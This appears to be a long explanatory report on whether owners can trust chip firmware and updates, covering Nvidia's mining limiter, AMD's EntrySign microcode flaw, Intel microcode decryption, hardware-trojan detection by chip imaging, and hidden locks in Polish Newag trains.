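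Ethereum ended mining on September 15, 2022, which left the limiter with little purpose. Nvidia released Windows driver 522.25 on October 12. *GeForce RTX 4090 Game Ready Driver* (Burnes, 2022) presents it as the driver for a new graphics card, but it also lifted the mining limit. Linux driver 520.56.06 did the same, according to *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs* (Shilov, 2022).

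Nvidia did not mention the change in the release notes, as TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) points out. People learned of it when a Reddit user found that their RTX 3080 Ti was mining at twice its usual rate.

PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) confirms the change with a separate test on the same model. The testers mined Ethereum Classic, an offshoot of Ethereum whose nearly identical algorithm the limiter also slowed. Their rate rose from 75 MH/s with driver 516.41 to over 103 MH/s with 522.25. The increase was well short of a doubling, perhaps because the mining program was already recovering some of the lost speed under the old driver.

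A revised RTX 3060 reached 47 MH/s with the new driver, according to Guru3D's *In the latest driver, NVIDIA removes the hashrate limiter*. The limit seems to have stayed off, since the *NVIDIA RTX 3060* page of the mining service Kryptex listed the card at 46 MH/s on Ethereum's old algorithm in September 2026.

### One chip at two speeds

The Legit Reviews test is strong evidence that software alone can set a chip's speed for a particular kind of work. The silicon was the same in both runs, so nobody could have predicted the two speeds from the circuits alone.

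Nvidia could also choose which cards the limiter slowed. Before the RTX 3060's launch, PC Gamer's staff assumed that the new card's driver would slow mining on the earlier RTX 30 cards too. Nvidia told them it would not, as PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* reports. Owners of those earlier cards could install the new driver and continue mining at full speed.

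For owners worried about updates, the removal of the limit may be more relevant than its introduction. Nvidia removed it through an ordinary driver update that made existing cards much faster at mining, and did not mention the change in the release notes. This change benefited owners, but an update that slowed a program could arrive the same way.

The mining limiter was still very different from a hidden kill switch. Nvidia announced it before the RTX 3060 went on sale, and every RTX 3060 had it from the start. Nobody had to send the cards a command, and Nvidia never used an update to impose the limit on people who had bought a full-speed card. That would have been harder, because someone who bought an RTX 3080 in 2020 already had drivers without the limit and could have refused to install a newer one.

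The limiter also worked poorly against owners with a financial reason to remove it. A similar limit on AI chips might face much stronger opponents. HWCooling warns that if Nvidia used such a limit to comply with export rules, a government could use espionage to get an unrestricted driver.

### Limits on AI arithmetic

That warning concerned the RTX 5090D, a version of Nvidia's RTX 5090 for the Chinese market. The two cards have the same hardware specifications, but the Chinese version's AI rating is 29% lower, at 2,375 trillion operations per second instead of 3,352. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* reports one forum user's unconfirmed claim that the card locks itself after three seconds if it detects certain AI or mining workloads. The lower rating doesn't prove that the card recognises workloads, because Nvidia could get the same result by slowing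 certain instructions in every program.

Nvidia's GeForce RTX 20, 30 and 40 cards have a fixed limit of this kind. One of the most common types of AI arithmetic multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds up the results in a more precise 32-bit format. These cards run it at half the speed of a less precise version. Nvidia lists this limit in its specification sheets. Some of its professional cards use the same chips without the limit.

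In October 2026, independent developers lifted the limit on all three generations, according to TechSpot's *Modders unlock hidden AI power on Nvidia RTX 20-, 30-, and 40-series* (2026). This raised an RTX 4090's peak rate from 165.6 to 331.6 trillion operations per second and an RTX 3090 Ti's measured rate from 87.5 to 157.4. Real workloads on an RTX 4090 gained only 12% to 34%, and chatbots generated text at almost the same speed as before, because text generation depends mainly on memory speed.

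Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* calls this a firmware exploit, but the developers did not have to install new board firmware or change the hardware, as *Modders Unlock GeForce RTX 20, 30 And 40 GPUs* (Harper, 2026) also reports. The oldest of these cards date from 2018, so for eight years some owners had been running this arithmetic at half speed on chips that could go faster.

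## AMD and Intel microcode: patches that change a processor's instructions

Nvidia's limits changed how fast a graphics card ran certain programs. An update to a central processor (CPU), the chip that runs a computer's operating system and most of its programs, can go further and change the result of a single instruction.

A program reaches the CPU as a list of instructions, such as "add these two numbers." The CPU's circuits work in smaller steps called micro-operations. Fixed circuits convert a simple instruction like addition, usually into one micro-operation. For more complex instructions, the CPU runs short built-in programs, called microcode, that list the steps. *CustomProcessingUnit*, a study of Intel's microcode by Borrello, Easdon and colleagues, notes that a complex instruction can need more than 50 micro-operations. One instruction that depends on microcode is RDRAND, which gives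 a program a random number.

### How a patch gets into the processor

A CPU's original microcode is in read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture. Intel therefore added a small writable memory for corrections in 1995, the year after a division error in its Pentium chip became notorious. AMD's CPUs have accepted microcode updates since at least 2003, according to *The Angry Path to Zen* (Kollenda, 2025). Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues point out in *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* that the makers can use these updates to correct a CPU in place, without special hardware.

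Borrello and colleagues studied Goldmont, an Intel design for low-power chips. Its read-only memory has space for 7,936 groups of three micro-operations, and its writable memory has space for 128. A patch puts replacement microcode in part of the writable memory and marks up to 64 places where the CPU should switch to it from the original. The CPU then switches automatically whenever a program uses a patched instruction, with no change to the program itself.

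The computer has to reload the patch each time it starts. The BIOS, the start-up firmware on the computer's main circuit board, usually loads one patch, and the operating system may then load a newer one. Altered microcode on an AMD chip lasts only until the next restart, according to TechRadar's *Security flaw means AMD Zen CPUs can be "jailbroken"*.

Microcode patches are probably the clearest public evidence that an update can change what a chip does after it has been manufactured. Anyone with a suitable patch can run the same instruction on the same chip with and without the patch and compare the results.

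### The flaw in AMD's signature check

An AMD CPU is supposed to accept only microcode patches that AMD has signed. In September 2024, Google's security team told AMD that it could make AMD CPUs accept patches that Google had written. The team called the flaw EntrySign. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) reproduces Google's advisory, which lists the Zen 1 to Zen 4 generations as affected. AMD added Zen 5 to the list in April 2025. An attacker needs administrator rights on the physical machine, so a cloud customer inside a virtual machine can't use the flaw.

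The mistake was in how AMD computed the digest, the short summary of a patch that AMD signs. The signature prevents forgery only if nobody can make a second patch with the same digest. AMD used a function designed for another purpose, which was safe here only as long as a certain key stayed secret. But every CPU uses that key to check patches, so AMD had to build it into every chip. It also used the same key from Zen 1 until at least Zen 4. Solar Designer reports that Google's team pointed out that someone who extracted the key from one CPU could attack all the others that shared it.

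The team didn't need AMD's signing key because it could make a new patch that matched an existing AMD signature. A chipmaker can therefore keep its signing key secret and still lose control of updates if its chips check signatures badly.

AMD gave its customers a fix in December 2024, and Google waited until February 3, 2025 to announce the flaw. But the news got out in January, when the computer maker ASUS mentioned the fix on a download page for one of its circuit boards. Tavis Ormandy of Google's team complained publicly that this was the only available copy of the patch. ASUS removed the mention within a day or two.

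For a while, the flaw gave outsiders the power over these CPUs that AMD has always had.

### A random number that is always 4

To demonstrate the flaw, Google's team published a patch that makes RDRAND return the number 4 every time. The team tested it on a server CPU and a laptop CPU.

This matters because encryption keys are random numbers. Suppose a program makes a 256-bit key by calling RDRAND four times for 64 bits each. Normally there are 2^256 possible keys, far too many for anyone to try. With the patch installed, the program gets 4, 4, 4 and 4, and so does every other program that makes its keys this way. An attacker who knows about the patch can read the encrypted data without guessing. When a different flaw, in Intel's chips, exposed the output of RDRAND, Intel warned that an attacker might be able to work out encryption keys from it, according to Sophos' *Intel patches chip flaw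 that could leak your cryptographic secrets*.

The rest of the chip would look normal and give normal test results. It would run programs at the usual speed and do arithmetic correctly. Its random-number circuits would still work, but RDRAND would no longer return their output.

A programmer who printed a few keys would soon notice the repeated 4s. A more careful attacker could have the patch encrypt a simple count (1, 2, 3 and so on) with a secret key and return the results. The attacker could calculate every number, but the numbers would still pass statistical tests for randomness, so testing the output is a poor defence against a deliberate change.

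Google's team deliberately made its demonstration harmless. Besides returning a random number, RDRAND sets a flag that shows whether the number is valid. The team's patch always set this flag to "invalid," so correctly written software would reject the number.

AMD has since had a real fault without that safeguard. In October 2025, AMD confirmed that on Zen 5 chips the 16-bit and 32-bit versions of RDSEED, a related instruction, returned zero too often to be random while reporting success. Software that checked the flag would have accepted these zeros. Within a week, AMD released a microcode patch to fix the fault on some of its server chips. Loading a patch can also create a security flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2024-21977* (2025), an entry in a database of security flaws, describes incomplete cleanup after a patch loads on AMD chips, which an attacker with high privileges could use to make RDRAND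 less random.

Software can protect itself against a faulty RDRAND, as Linux does, by mixing in randomness from other sources, such as the timing of hardware events. This defense is much less reliable against malicious microcode, which could also tamper with other instructions the software uses.

### How AMD repaired the check

The flawed check was in the CPU's read-only memory, so AMD couldn't remove it from chips it had already sold. Instead, it released an update that replaces the checking routine with one that uses a secure digest. A separate security processor in the CPU installs the new routine at start-up, before the main processor cores can load an altered patch.

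The full fix has to come in a BIOS update, so each computer maker had to prepare and release its own version. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), a guide for users of that version of Linux, explains that updating the operating system is not enough, and that a machine with the old BIOS can't load AMD's newer patches because it can't check their signatures. The operating system can still give such a machine the last compatible set, from October 2025, but an owner who refuses the BIOS update will miss any later corrections.

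According to Ubuntu's guide, Linux also compares the digests of AMD patches with a list of known ones before loading them, starting with version 6.14. This would stop an unfamiliar patch even if its signature passed verification. It wouldn't stop an intruder who could replace the operating system, and it doesn't establish whether a patch on the list is harmless.

Customers who rent a virtual machine with confidential computing can check the CPU's attestation report for the fix. The CPUID instruction, which gives software details about the processor, is less reliable because it is microcoded, and a malicious patch could change its output.

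There is no public evidence that anyone has used EntrySign in an attack. AMD had received no reports of one by June 2025, according to MiTAC's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025). The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation in a July 2025 assessment, included in CIRCL's *CVE-2024-36347* (2025). This is only moderately reassuring, because a malicious patch disappears when the machine restarts and may leave few traces.

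### Reading Intel's patches

Intel signs and encrypts its patches. In 2020, researchers Mark Ermolov, Maxim Goryachy and Dmitry Sklyarov obtained the key that decrypts patches for the Goldmont family, whose chips were mostly in cheap laptops and desktops. *Intel's Secret Key to Decrypt Microcode Patches is Exposed* (Rosenquist, 2020) reports that the work took many months.

The key that decrypts Intel's microcode patches isn't enough to install other patches on an ordinary Goldmont CPU, which rejects any patch without Intel's signature. Techzine's *Researches extract security key for microcode in Intel CPU* suggests that people could use the key this way. To run their own microcode, Borrello and colleagues needed a chip in a special debugging mode, which outsiders had switched on only by exploiting a flaw that Intel has since patched.

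Once they could read the microcode, Borrello and colleagues worked out how the CPU handles an update. The CPU copies the patch into a protected area that other software can't read. It checks that the patch is for the right model and that its security version is no lower than the current one. It then confirms that the public key supplied with the patch is Intel's, decrypts the patch and verifies the signature. The researchers judged the signature check strong. They found one minor weakness in how the CPU stores the patch during decryption, but couldn't use it to load a patch of their own.

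Researchers also found that a Goldmont patch is a small program that the CPU runs during the update, not just a list of replacement instructions. The program can send commands to other parts of the chip and take different steps depending on the state of the CPU. The same encrypted file could therefore make two chips behave differently.

The researchers could also read the microcode for RDRAND on these chips. Its ten micro-operations fetch a value from the random-number circuits, pass it to the program and set the flag. Someone who reads them can rule out a trick like Google's in the microcode, but not a fault in the circuits that supply the value.

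With the debugging mode on, the team wrote several patches. One made RDRAND return the text "Hello World!" Another made division always take the same time, because differences in timing can reveal secret numbers to an eavesdropper. Division normally took 22 to 40 clock cycles on the test chip, and with the patch it took 438. The patch was meant to improve security, but it also made a common instruction at least ten times slower in every program that used it, without any change to the programs.

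Very little of this was possible on Intel's other chips. The decryption key differs between generations, and Hackaday's *Down the Intel Microcode Rabbit Hole* (2022) lists keys for only two product lines, the low-power Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake. Borrello and colleagues expected many of their findings about the update process to apply to other Intel designs, but couldn't read those designs' patches to check.

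### Should makers encrypt firmware?

One reason to encrypt patches is to protect trade secrets, since microcode shows how a company has solved difficult design problems. But encrypting patches hides only a small part of a chip's microcode. Goldmont has 62 times as much space for microcode in its read-only memory as for patches. Kollenda's team read the permanent microcode of a Zen 1 chip with an electron microscope, and a rival chipmaker could presumably do the same.

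A better reason to encrypt patches is that a patch can show attackers which mistake it corrects, as Techzine points out. They could then attack machines whose owners haven't installed it yet. Computer makers had the EntrySign fix for almost seven weeks before Google's announcement, and when it leaked, people online were already discussing how to extract such patches. Encryption slows attackers down. But this benefit shrinks as owners install the update, and a maker could publish a readable version some months later. Some machines never get updated, so a cautious maker could always find a reason to wait longer.

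The two cases suggest that encrypting patches adds little protection against tampering. On Goldmont, the encryption failed but the signature check still worked, so outsiders could read patches but couldn't get an ordinary chip to accept their own. AMD encrypts its patches too, and Google's team still got its own patches accepted because the signature check was weak.

Secrecy may have helped AMD's mistake survive. Zen 1 went on sale in 2017, and Google reported the flaw seven years later, after reverse-engineering the undocumented process that checks patches. AMD had used the wrong kind of function for a digest, a mistake many cryptographers would recognise from a written description. Publishing the process might not have led to an earlier discovery, but it would have allowed far more people to examine it.

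Secrecy also means that the companies distributing patches know little about what is in them. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, says in *CVE-2024-36347* that it mostly passes such updates on to customers, with "no possibility of influencing or even documenting the changes." Most of its customers are even less able to find out what an update changes.

Even readable microcode would be hard to understand. Borrello and colleagues had to define the meaning of 8,350 micro-operations before their software could analyze Goldmont's microcode, and Kollenda says that much of AMD's remains a mystery. Even so, the evidence from AMD and Intel supports temporarily delaying the publication of patches much better than keeping them secret forever.

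### CPUs and AI accelerators

Nvidia also signs its GPU firmware and encrypts some of it, so the owner of an H100 is in roughly the same position as the owner of an Intel CPU whose key has never leaked, although the two kinds of chip differ in important ways.

CPU microcode defines what some instructions do, while the H100's firmware runs on controllers beside the arithmetic units. The AMD and Intel cases therefore don't show that an update could make an H100 multiply incorrectly. Even on a CPU, a patch can't directly change the simplest instructions, because they don't use microcode. But firmware can slow or stop an accelerator without changing how it multiplies.

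AMD's flaw directly affected one AI accelerator, the Instinct MI300A, which combines CPU cores and a GPU in one package. The flaw was in the CPU cores. CIRCL's list of 46 affected product lines includes the MI300A but none of AMD's GPU-only accelerators. Those have had other flaws, and a security bulletin from AMD (2026) lists fixes for its Instinct accelerator cards.

Nearly every AI server also has ordinary CPUs, which run the driver and send work to the accelerators. Malicious microcode in these CPUs could interfere with that work without changing the accelerators' firmware. It could also undermine the H100's confidential mode, which relies on the CPU to protect the customer's virtual machine. Google warned in its advisory that EntrySign could defeat this protection on AMD's server chips.

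CPUs have also been much easier for researchers to study than AI chips. Borrello and colleagues did all their tests on the Celeron N3350, a laptop processor cheap enough to experiment on freely. An H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars, so far fewer independent researchers can risk breaking one. A lack of published flaws in the H100's signature checks would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than the same lack for a common CPU.

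## What examining the silicon can and cannot show

An owner who distrusts an AI chip could have it examined under a microscope. Microscopes are good at finding altered circuits, at least on older chips, and researchers have used an electron microscope to read the permanent microcode of an AMD processor. But microscopes are much less useful for predicting what a chip with replaceable firmware will do.

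### From a packaged chip to a picture

A chip's package contains a thin piece of silicon called a die, which has transistors on one face and layers of metal wiring above them. A laboratory usually exposes the die by dissolving the plastic package in acid. It then removes the layers one at a time by etching, polishing or bombarding them with ions. A scanning electron microscope photographs each layer in many overlapping tiles, which software joins into one picture. Other software identifies the wires and transistors and follows the connections between layers to reconstruct the circuit.

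All of this destroys the chip. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on reverse-engineering hardware, notes that perfect results require several samples of the same chip, partly because mistakes in removing a layer are irreversible.

An inspector who has the chip's design files can compare the chip with them by photographing only one layer. Designers build most digital circuits from standard cells, which are small ready-made blocks such as an AND gate. The inspector removes silicon from the back of the die until the cells are visible, photographs them, and compares each one with the type listed in the design files.

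### Forty planted changes

Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested this shortcut on four chips made with processes from 90 down to 28 nanometres (a smaller number generally means smaller transistors). They couldn't alter finished chips, so one team made ten changes to each chip's design files instead. A second team then looked for differences between the files and the chips without knowing what or where they were.

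Each chip had four "added" cells, where the altered file showed only filler but the chip had working logic. The other six were "replaced" cells, where the file listed a different type of logic cell from the one in the chip. To find added cells, the software looked for vias, tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots in the images, because filler has none. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with another of the same listed type.

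The second team found 37 of the 40 changes, including all 16 added cells. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. The software also raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, 161 of them caused by dust or debris. A few hundred false alarms are tolerable because a person can check each one by eye. But a speck of dust or a hair can also hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

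Three years later, *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) analysed the same images with a better method. The method averaged the positions of the vias over up to 50 examples of each cell type, then checked whether any cell matched another type better than its own. It found all 24 replaced cells, but at 65 nm the software misidentified bright flaws in the images as vias, which caused thousands of false alarms.

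| Chip | Cells | Replaced cells found by Puschner and colleagues | False alarms | Replaced cells found by Dorschel and colleagues | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The perfect score offers limited reassurance because the first team placed its changes at random, while a skilled attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells in the 28 nm set that do different jobs but have identical via patterns. Most of these pairs are a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which turns 1s into 0s and 0s into 1s.

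To find out how much damage such a swap could do, the researchers altered the design of Ibex, a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in the 28 nm version made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. They didn't manufacture the altered processor, but they knew from their existing microscope images of the cells that the swap would not be visible. More elaborate imaging might tell some of these pairs apart, at a much higher cost.

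A designer can avoid the problem by leaving out the look-alike cells, and doing so increased the area of the 28 nm design by only 0.013%. But this has to happen before manufacture, so a customer who buys the finished chip can't do it.

Both studies also assume that the original design is trustworthy and that the danger arises in the factory or in transport, as the abstract by Puschner and colleagues makes clear. If the designer had put a shutdown function in the design files, the chip would still match them. The owner of an H100 doesn't have Nvidia's files and so can't make the comparison without the company's help. Otherwise, the owner would have to reconstruct the whole circuit and work out what it does.

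### Newer and larger chips

The H100 is much harder to inspect than any of these four chips. TSMC makes it with a 4-nanometre-class process that uses FinFETs, transistors that stand up from the surface like fins. Karadağ and colleagues found only four papers on reverse-engineering FinFET chips and none on the design that has begun to replace FinFETs. They conclude that current chips "cannot be properly verified." Their survey covers published research, and government laboratories and specialist companies may well have more advanced methods.

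Size is another obstacle. Puschner and colleagues needed about 36 hours to photograph just under one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip. An H100 die covers 814 square millimetres, so one microscope working at that rate would need about three and a half years to photograph a single layer. The H100's smaller features would probably require more detailed images. The package also contains stacks of memory chips, and each would need its own inspection.

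*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests three ways to speed this up. A laboratory could remove layers from many copies at once, stopping at a different layer on each, use microscopes with many beams, or examine only the most important part of the chip, such as the security controller. The first two need more equipment, and the first also destroys more chips. The third seems the most practical, but it leaves out most of the places where someone could hide a circuit.

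### Looking without destroying

X-rays can image a chip in three dimensions and leave it intact. The sharpest images come from synchrotrons, which are particle accelerators the size of a building. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) describes scanning a 16 nm chip at the Swiss Light Source, using a method with a reported resolution of 19 nm. Ordinary laboratory equipment produces far coarser images. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports a laboratory system that could image 160 nm features, and says commercial tools usually have a resolution of 300 nm to 1 micrometre.

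Andrew Huang, a hardware designer known as "bunnie," developed a much cheaper method. Silicon is opaque to visible light but transparent to infrared light with a wavelength above about 1,000 nm. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes shining this light through the back of a chip and photographing the circuits with a lightly modified digital camera. The chip can stay on its circuit board. According to Huang's slides for the hacker conference 38C3, the method works only on "the shiny ones," meaning chips whose silicon back is exposed and unpainted.

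Huang later built a machine that photographs a whole chip in minutes, which he describes in *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* on his blog, bunniestudios. On a 130 nm chip, the images are sharp enough to count the logic gates. On a 22 nm chip, where a gate may be only a few pixels wide, the images can rule out the addition of more than a couple of dozen flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit). That is a tight limit, but 24 flip-flops are enough for a timer that counts seconds for 194 days.

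Infrared images can't resolve individual wires, so Huang wants to combine them with the scan chain, a built-in test path that manufacturers use to find defects. A malicious circuit could produce correct outputs during such a test and behave differently afterwards, but it would need extra gates, and the infrared images limit how many could be hidden. Chipmakers would have to share their test patterns, which they normally keep secret. Huang mainly intends the method for small security chips that store passwords and keys, and it would be much weaker on a chip as dense as an H100.

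### Circuits, fuses, firmware and settings

Suppose these practical problems were solved, and a laboratory could compare every transistor and wire in an H100 with a design known to have no backdoors. The owner still wouldn't know how the chip would behave, because that also depends on its fuses, firmware and settings.

Fuse settings differ from chip to chip. Each H100 has its own identity key, and a maker can leave some fuses unset at the factory and set them later. A laboratory that destroys one chip to examine it might learn the state of that chip's fuses, but not the state of the fuses in any other chip.

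The chip being examined may not contain the firmware. The driver supplies the H100's GSP firmware at each start, so a microscope couldn't find that code in the chip however sharp its images were. The board firmware and the card's stored settings are on the card, in rewritable memory. Such memory typically stores data as electric charge, which an ordinary picture of the circuits doesn't show.

Even a perfect image of the RTX 3060's circuits would not have shown whether Nvidia's limiter was slowing the card's cryptocurrency mining.

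An inspection therefore establishes what circuits the examined chips had on the day the laboratory inspected them. Setting another fuse later would permanently mark the chip, but the firmware and settings can change without altering the circuits. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI chips through firmware, relies on this when it suggests that a later update could give the maker finer control over how customers use their chips.

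### What a good inspection does establish

Firmware can use only the circuits already in a chip, so a complete inspection sets an outer limit on what any future update could do. This limit is valuable for assessing the risk of spying and secret communication, but much less so for shutdown, because every accelerator needs circuits that lower its clock speed and reset it, and firmware could use them to disable the chip.

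Inspection can also recover read-only code, including the first code a chip runs. AMD's flawed signature check was in read-only memory, so someone who read that code carefully enough could have found the flaw.

Baker and colleagues give another reason to examine a chip's first start-up code. The chip's attestation report depends on firmware measuring itself and the code that follows, so malicious firmware at the start of the chain could report false measurements. Images of the memory that holds this code could rule that out, which would give the owner better grounds for believing the chip's later reports about its firmware. This may be the best use of a microscope on an AI chip, because examining a few samples would also provide evidence about chips that nobody had cut open.

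An inspector may also be able to tell whether the chip has an update path and whose signature it accepts. If a simple chip keeps all its code in read-only memory and has no way to load more, good images could be nearly enough to determine how it will behave. On an H100, they would confirm an update path that Nvidia already documents.

Physical examination can also help catch an owner who tampers with a chip to escape controls. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for checking compliance with rules on AI training, points out that most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide from an inspector. Inspection does little for an owner worried about the chip's maker, because a signed firmware update does not damage the chip.

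### Testing a running chip

If pictures of the chip don't capture its firmware, the owner could run the chip with the firmware installed and watch for unexpected behavior. This tests the circuits, fuses, firmware and settings together, and it would catch a function that is always active, such as a permanent speed limit. It is poor at catching a function planted to activate only under a specific condition.

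If the firmware halves the chip's speed after 500 hours of use, the chip will pass every test in a 400-hour trial and slow down after another 100 hours of use. A 600-hour trial would catch this, but the owner doesn't know the threshold, which could be 20,000 hours, or more than two years of continuous use. The owner could run a few chips more than the others, so that they reach any threshold well before the rest and give early warning. If the chip gets its time from the server, setting the server's clock forward might expose a condition based on the date.

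Researchers have built similar triggers into circuits to study how well they stay hidden. One in *TroPUF* (2026) counts uses and acts only after a large number. Another needs three particular inputs in the right order and starts again if the order is wrong, so it is unlikely to go off by accident.

A secret input is harder still to find. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) gives the example of a trigger that responds to only one of the 2^n possible n-bit inputs. With 128 bits, there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities. A billion testers, each trying a billion inputs per second, would need about 10^13 years to try them all, which is hundreds of times the age of the universe.

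Measuring a chip's power use is another way to test it without damage. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) states that such methods are worse than imaging at locating an added circuit and may need larger samples to limit false alarms. They would probably be even worse at detecting a condition planted in firmware. Until the condition is met, the controller only has to make an occasional comparison, and the power this takes would be too small to notice among the hundreds of watts an H100 uses.

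Imaging has an advantage over testing because dormant circuits are as visible as active ones. Dorschel and colleagues recommend it for this reason, even though it costs far more. The equivalent for firmware is reading the code, as some of the audits in later sections do.

### How many chips to examine

Electron microscopy destroys the chip, so the owner can only use chips that the laboratory has not examined. The owner has to have a random sample examined and draw conclusions about the rest.

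Suppose 1% of the chips in a very large delivery have altered circuits, and the laboratory always recognises an altered chip. If it examines 100 chips chosen at random, the chance that all of them are clean is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and in that case it would wrongly clear the delivery. To raise its chance of finding at least one altered chip from 63% to 95%, it would have to destroy 299 chips, which would cost almost $9 million at $30,000 each.

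These figures assume perfect inspection. If the laboratory recognises only half of the altered chips it examines, its chance of finding at least one in a sample of 100 falls to 39%. An attacker who alters fewer chips is also harder to catch. If 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000 are altered, a perfect inspection of 100 has only about a 10% chance of finding any.

Sampling works reasonably well against a factory that alters a large share of its chips, because nobody can add transistors to the remaining chips after delivery. Firmware, however, can be changed after delivery. Even if the laboratory examined 299 chips, found nothing wrong, and correctly concluded that the silicon in the whole delivery was unaltered, the next driver update could still change how every surviving chip behaves.

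## Hidden locks in Polish trains and a test of a Chinese bus in Norway

An owner who distrusts a device's firmware can search for a lock, which is planted code that stops the device under certain conditions, or for a channel through which someone could send such code later. In Poland, hired hackers found locks in the software of passenger trains. In Norway, a transport operator found a channel into a Chinese electric bus but reported no lock.

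### Trains that would not start

In 2021 the Polish regional operator Koleje Dolnośląskie invited bids to overhaul its eleven Impuls trains, which need major maintenance after a million kilometres. The trains' maker, Newag, lost to an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS). According to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023), SPS bid about $5.5 million and Newag about $750,000 more.

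SPS took the first train apart, sent the parts to their manufacturers for checking and put the train back together, following a manual of about 20,000 pages. In spring 2022 the computer showed that the train was ready to run. When the driver pushed the lever forward, the brakes released, but the train didn't move. The same thing happened with the next train, and with another Impuls at a workshop in Szczecin. Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the manual didn't mention one.

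Each day a train stood in the workshop cost SPS over $1,000 in penalties. Someone at SPS typed "Polish hackers" into Google and found Dragon Sector, a team known for winning hacking competitions. SPS hired two members of the team and a colleague with experience in industrial automation.

### How the team read the software

The three had a train that wouldn't move, two spare on-board computers and a programming kit from the computer's manufacturer. The kit could load new software but not copy out the existing software, and one of the spares stopped responding after they loaded an older version onto it. They eventually found a way to copy the software, then had to improve a free code-analysis tool before it could handle the computer's unusual processor.

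They copied the computer memory from both working and stopped trains and compared the copies. This was slow because almost every train had a different version of the software with different functions. But they found stored values that were set in one train and zero in another, and they could test their guesses at a desk. A computer removed from a train ran for a while before detecting that the rest of the train was missing, long enough to show whether it would let the motors start.

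About six weeks into this work, SPS learned that Koleje Dolnośląskie planned to cancel its contract within a week. The night before the operator's representatives were due to visit, the last working spare burned out, and the team repaired it with parts from the other one. The train started at 8:42 the next morning, 48 minutes before the visit. *Breaking DRM in Polish trains*, a conference talk by Redford, Q3K and MrTick (their nicknames), dates this first success to August 2022.

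Explaining why the train had stopped took much longer. The team spent months, and hundreds of hours, reading code from dozens of trains, and first presented its findings publicly in December 2023. BadCyber reports that the team found hidden functions in 24 of the 29 trains it examined. *Hacking a train* (Titterington, 2024) and Gizmodo also give 24 affected trains, but out of 30.

### The hidden conditions

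According to Titterington, the most common lock kept a train from running after it had stood still for a certain number of days. That happens during an overhaul but seldom in regular service.

The best-known lock stopped a train from running after it had spent at least ten days at one of several railway workshops, whose coordinates the team found in the code. The code defined each workshop as a small rectangle on the map, one of them about 770 by 650 metres. It also included Newag's own workshop, but the lock worked there only if an additional setting was on, presumably so that someone could test the lock.

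Other trains had locks that depended on a replaced part's serial number or on reaching a million kilometres. One train, 31WE-015, had a lock based on the date. Its computer reported a failed compressor if three things were true:

- the day was 21 or later
- the month was 11 or later
- the year was 2021 or later

The train was due for an overhaul in November 2021. It went in early and returned to service in January 2022, when the condition was false because the month was 1. It broke down on November 21, 2022, although nothing was wrong with its compressor. Whoever wrote the condition probably meant "any time after November 21, 2021", but had tested the day, month and year separately. The train therefore recovers on December 1, stops again on December 21 and recovers on January 1, so it is out of service for 21 days a year.

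None of these locks needed a message from outside. One train did have a mobile network modem, and its computer sent the train's lock status to it. The team removed the modem, and everything else kept working.

The team also found that a driver could release some locks by pressing the right sequence of buttons. According to BadCyber, a software update removed this option after the press reported that SPS had got a train running. Someone was therefore still changing the locks years after the trains were delivered.

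To release the other locks, the team changed stored values rather than the software, because altered software would have needed new safety certification before the trains could carry passengers. This didn't work for 31WE-015, whose lock depended only on the date, so the team left that train as it was.

### Newag's denial and the courts

Newag's *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025) denies that the company ever added anything to make trains fail or to stop competitors from servicing them. Newag argues that it had no motive, since maintenance is only about 5% of its business and breakdowns damage its reputation. It blames SPS for taking on the work without a licence for the control software, and suggests that unauthorised tampering could have caused the faults.

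The tampering theory doesn't fit the order of events, because the first trains stopped before SPS hired anyone to look at their software. Trains belonging to operators in several other parts of Poland had stopped too. In *Newag admits*, the journalist rysiek (2024) quotes a passage from Newag's lawsuit in which the company accepts that the team installed no modified software. The argument about motive is also weaker than it sounds. According to the abstract of the team's later 38C3 talk, *We've not been trained for this*, operators said they had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, which took the company ten minutes.

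Still, the team was working for a company that had competed with Newag for the overhaul, so its findings needed an independent check. According to rysiek, the national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, considered them trustworthy. Newag's spokesperson said in April 2024 that the source code it holds contains no such locks. Newag could support this by letting an outside expert compile that code and compare the result with the software on the trains.

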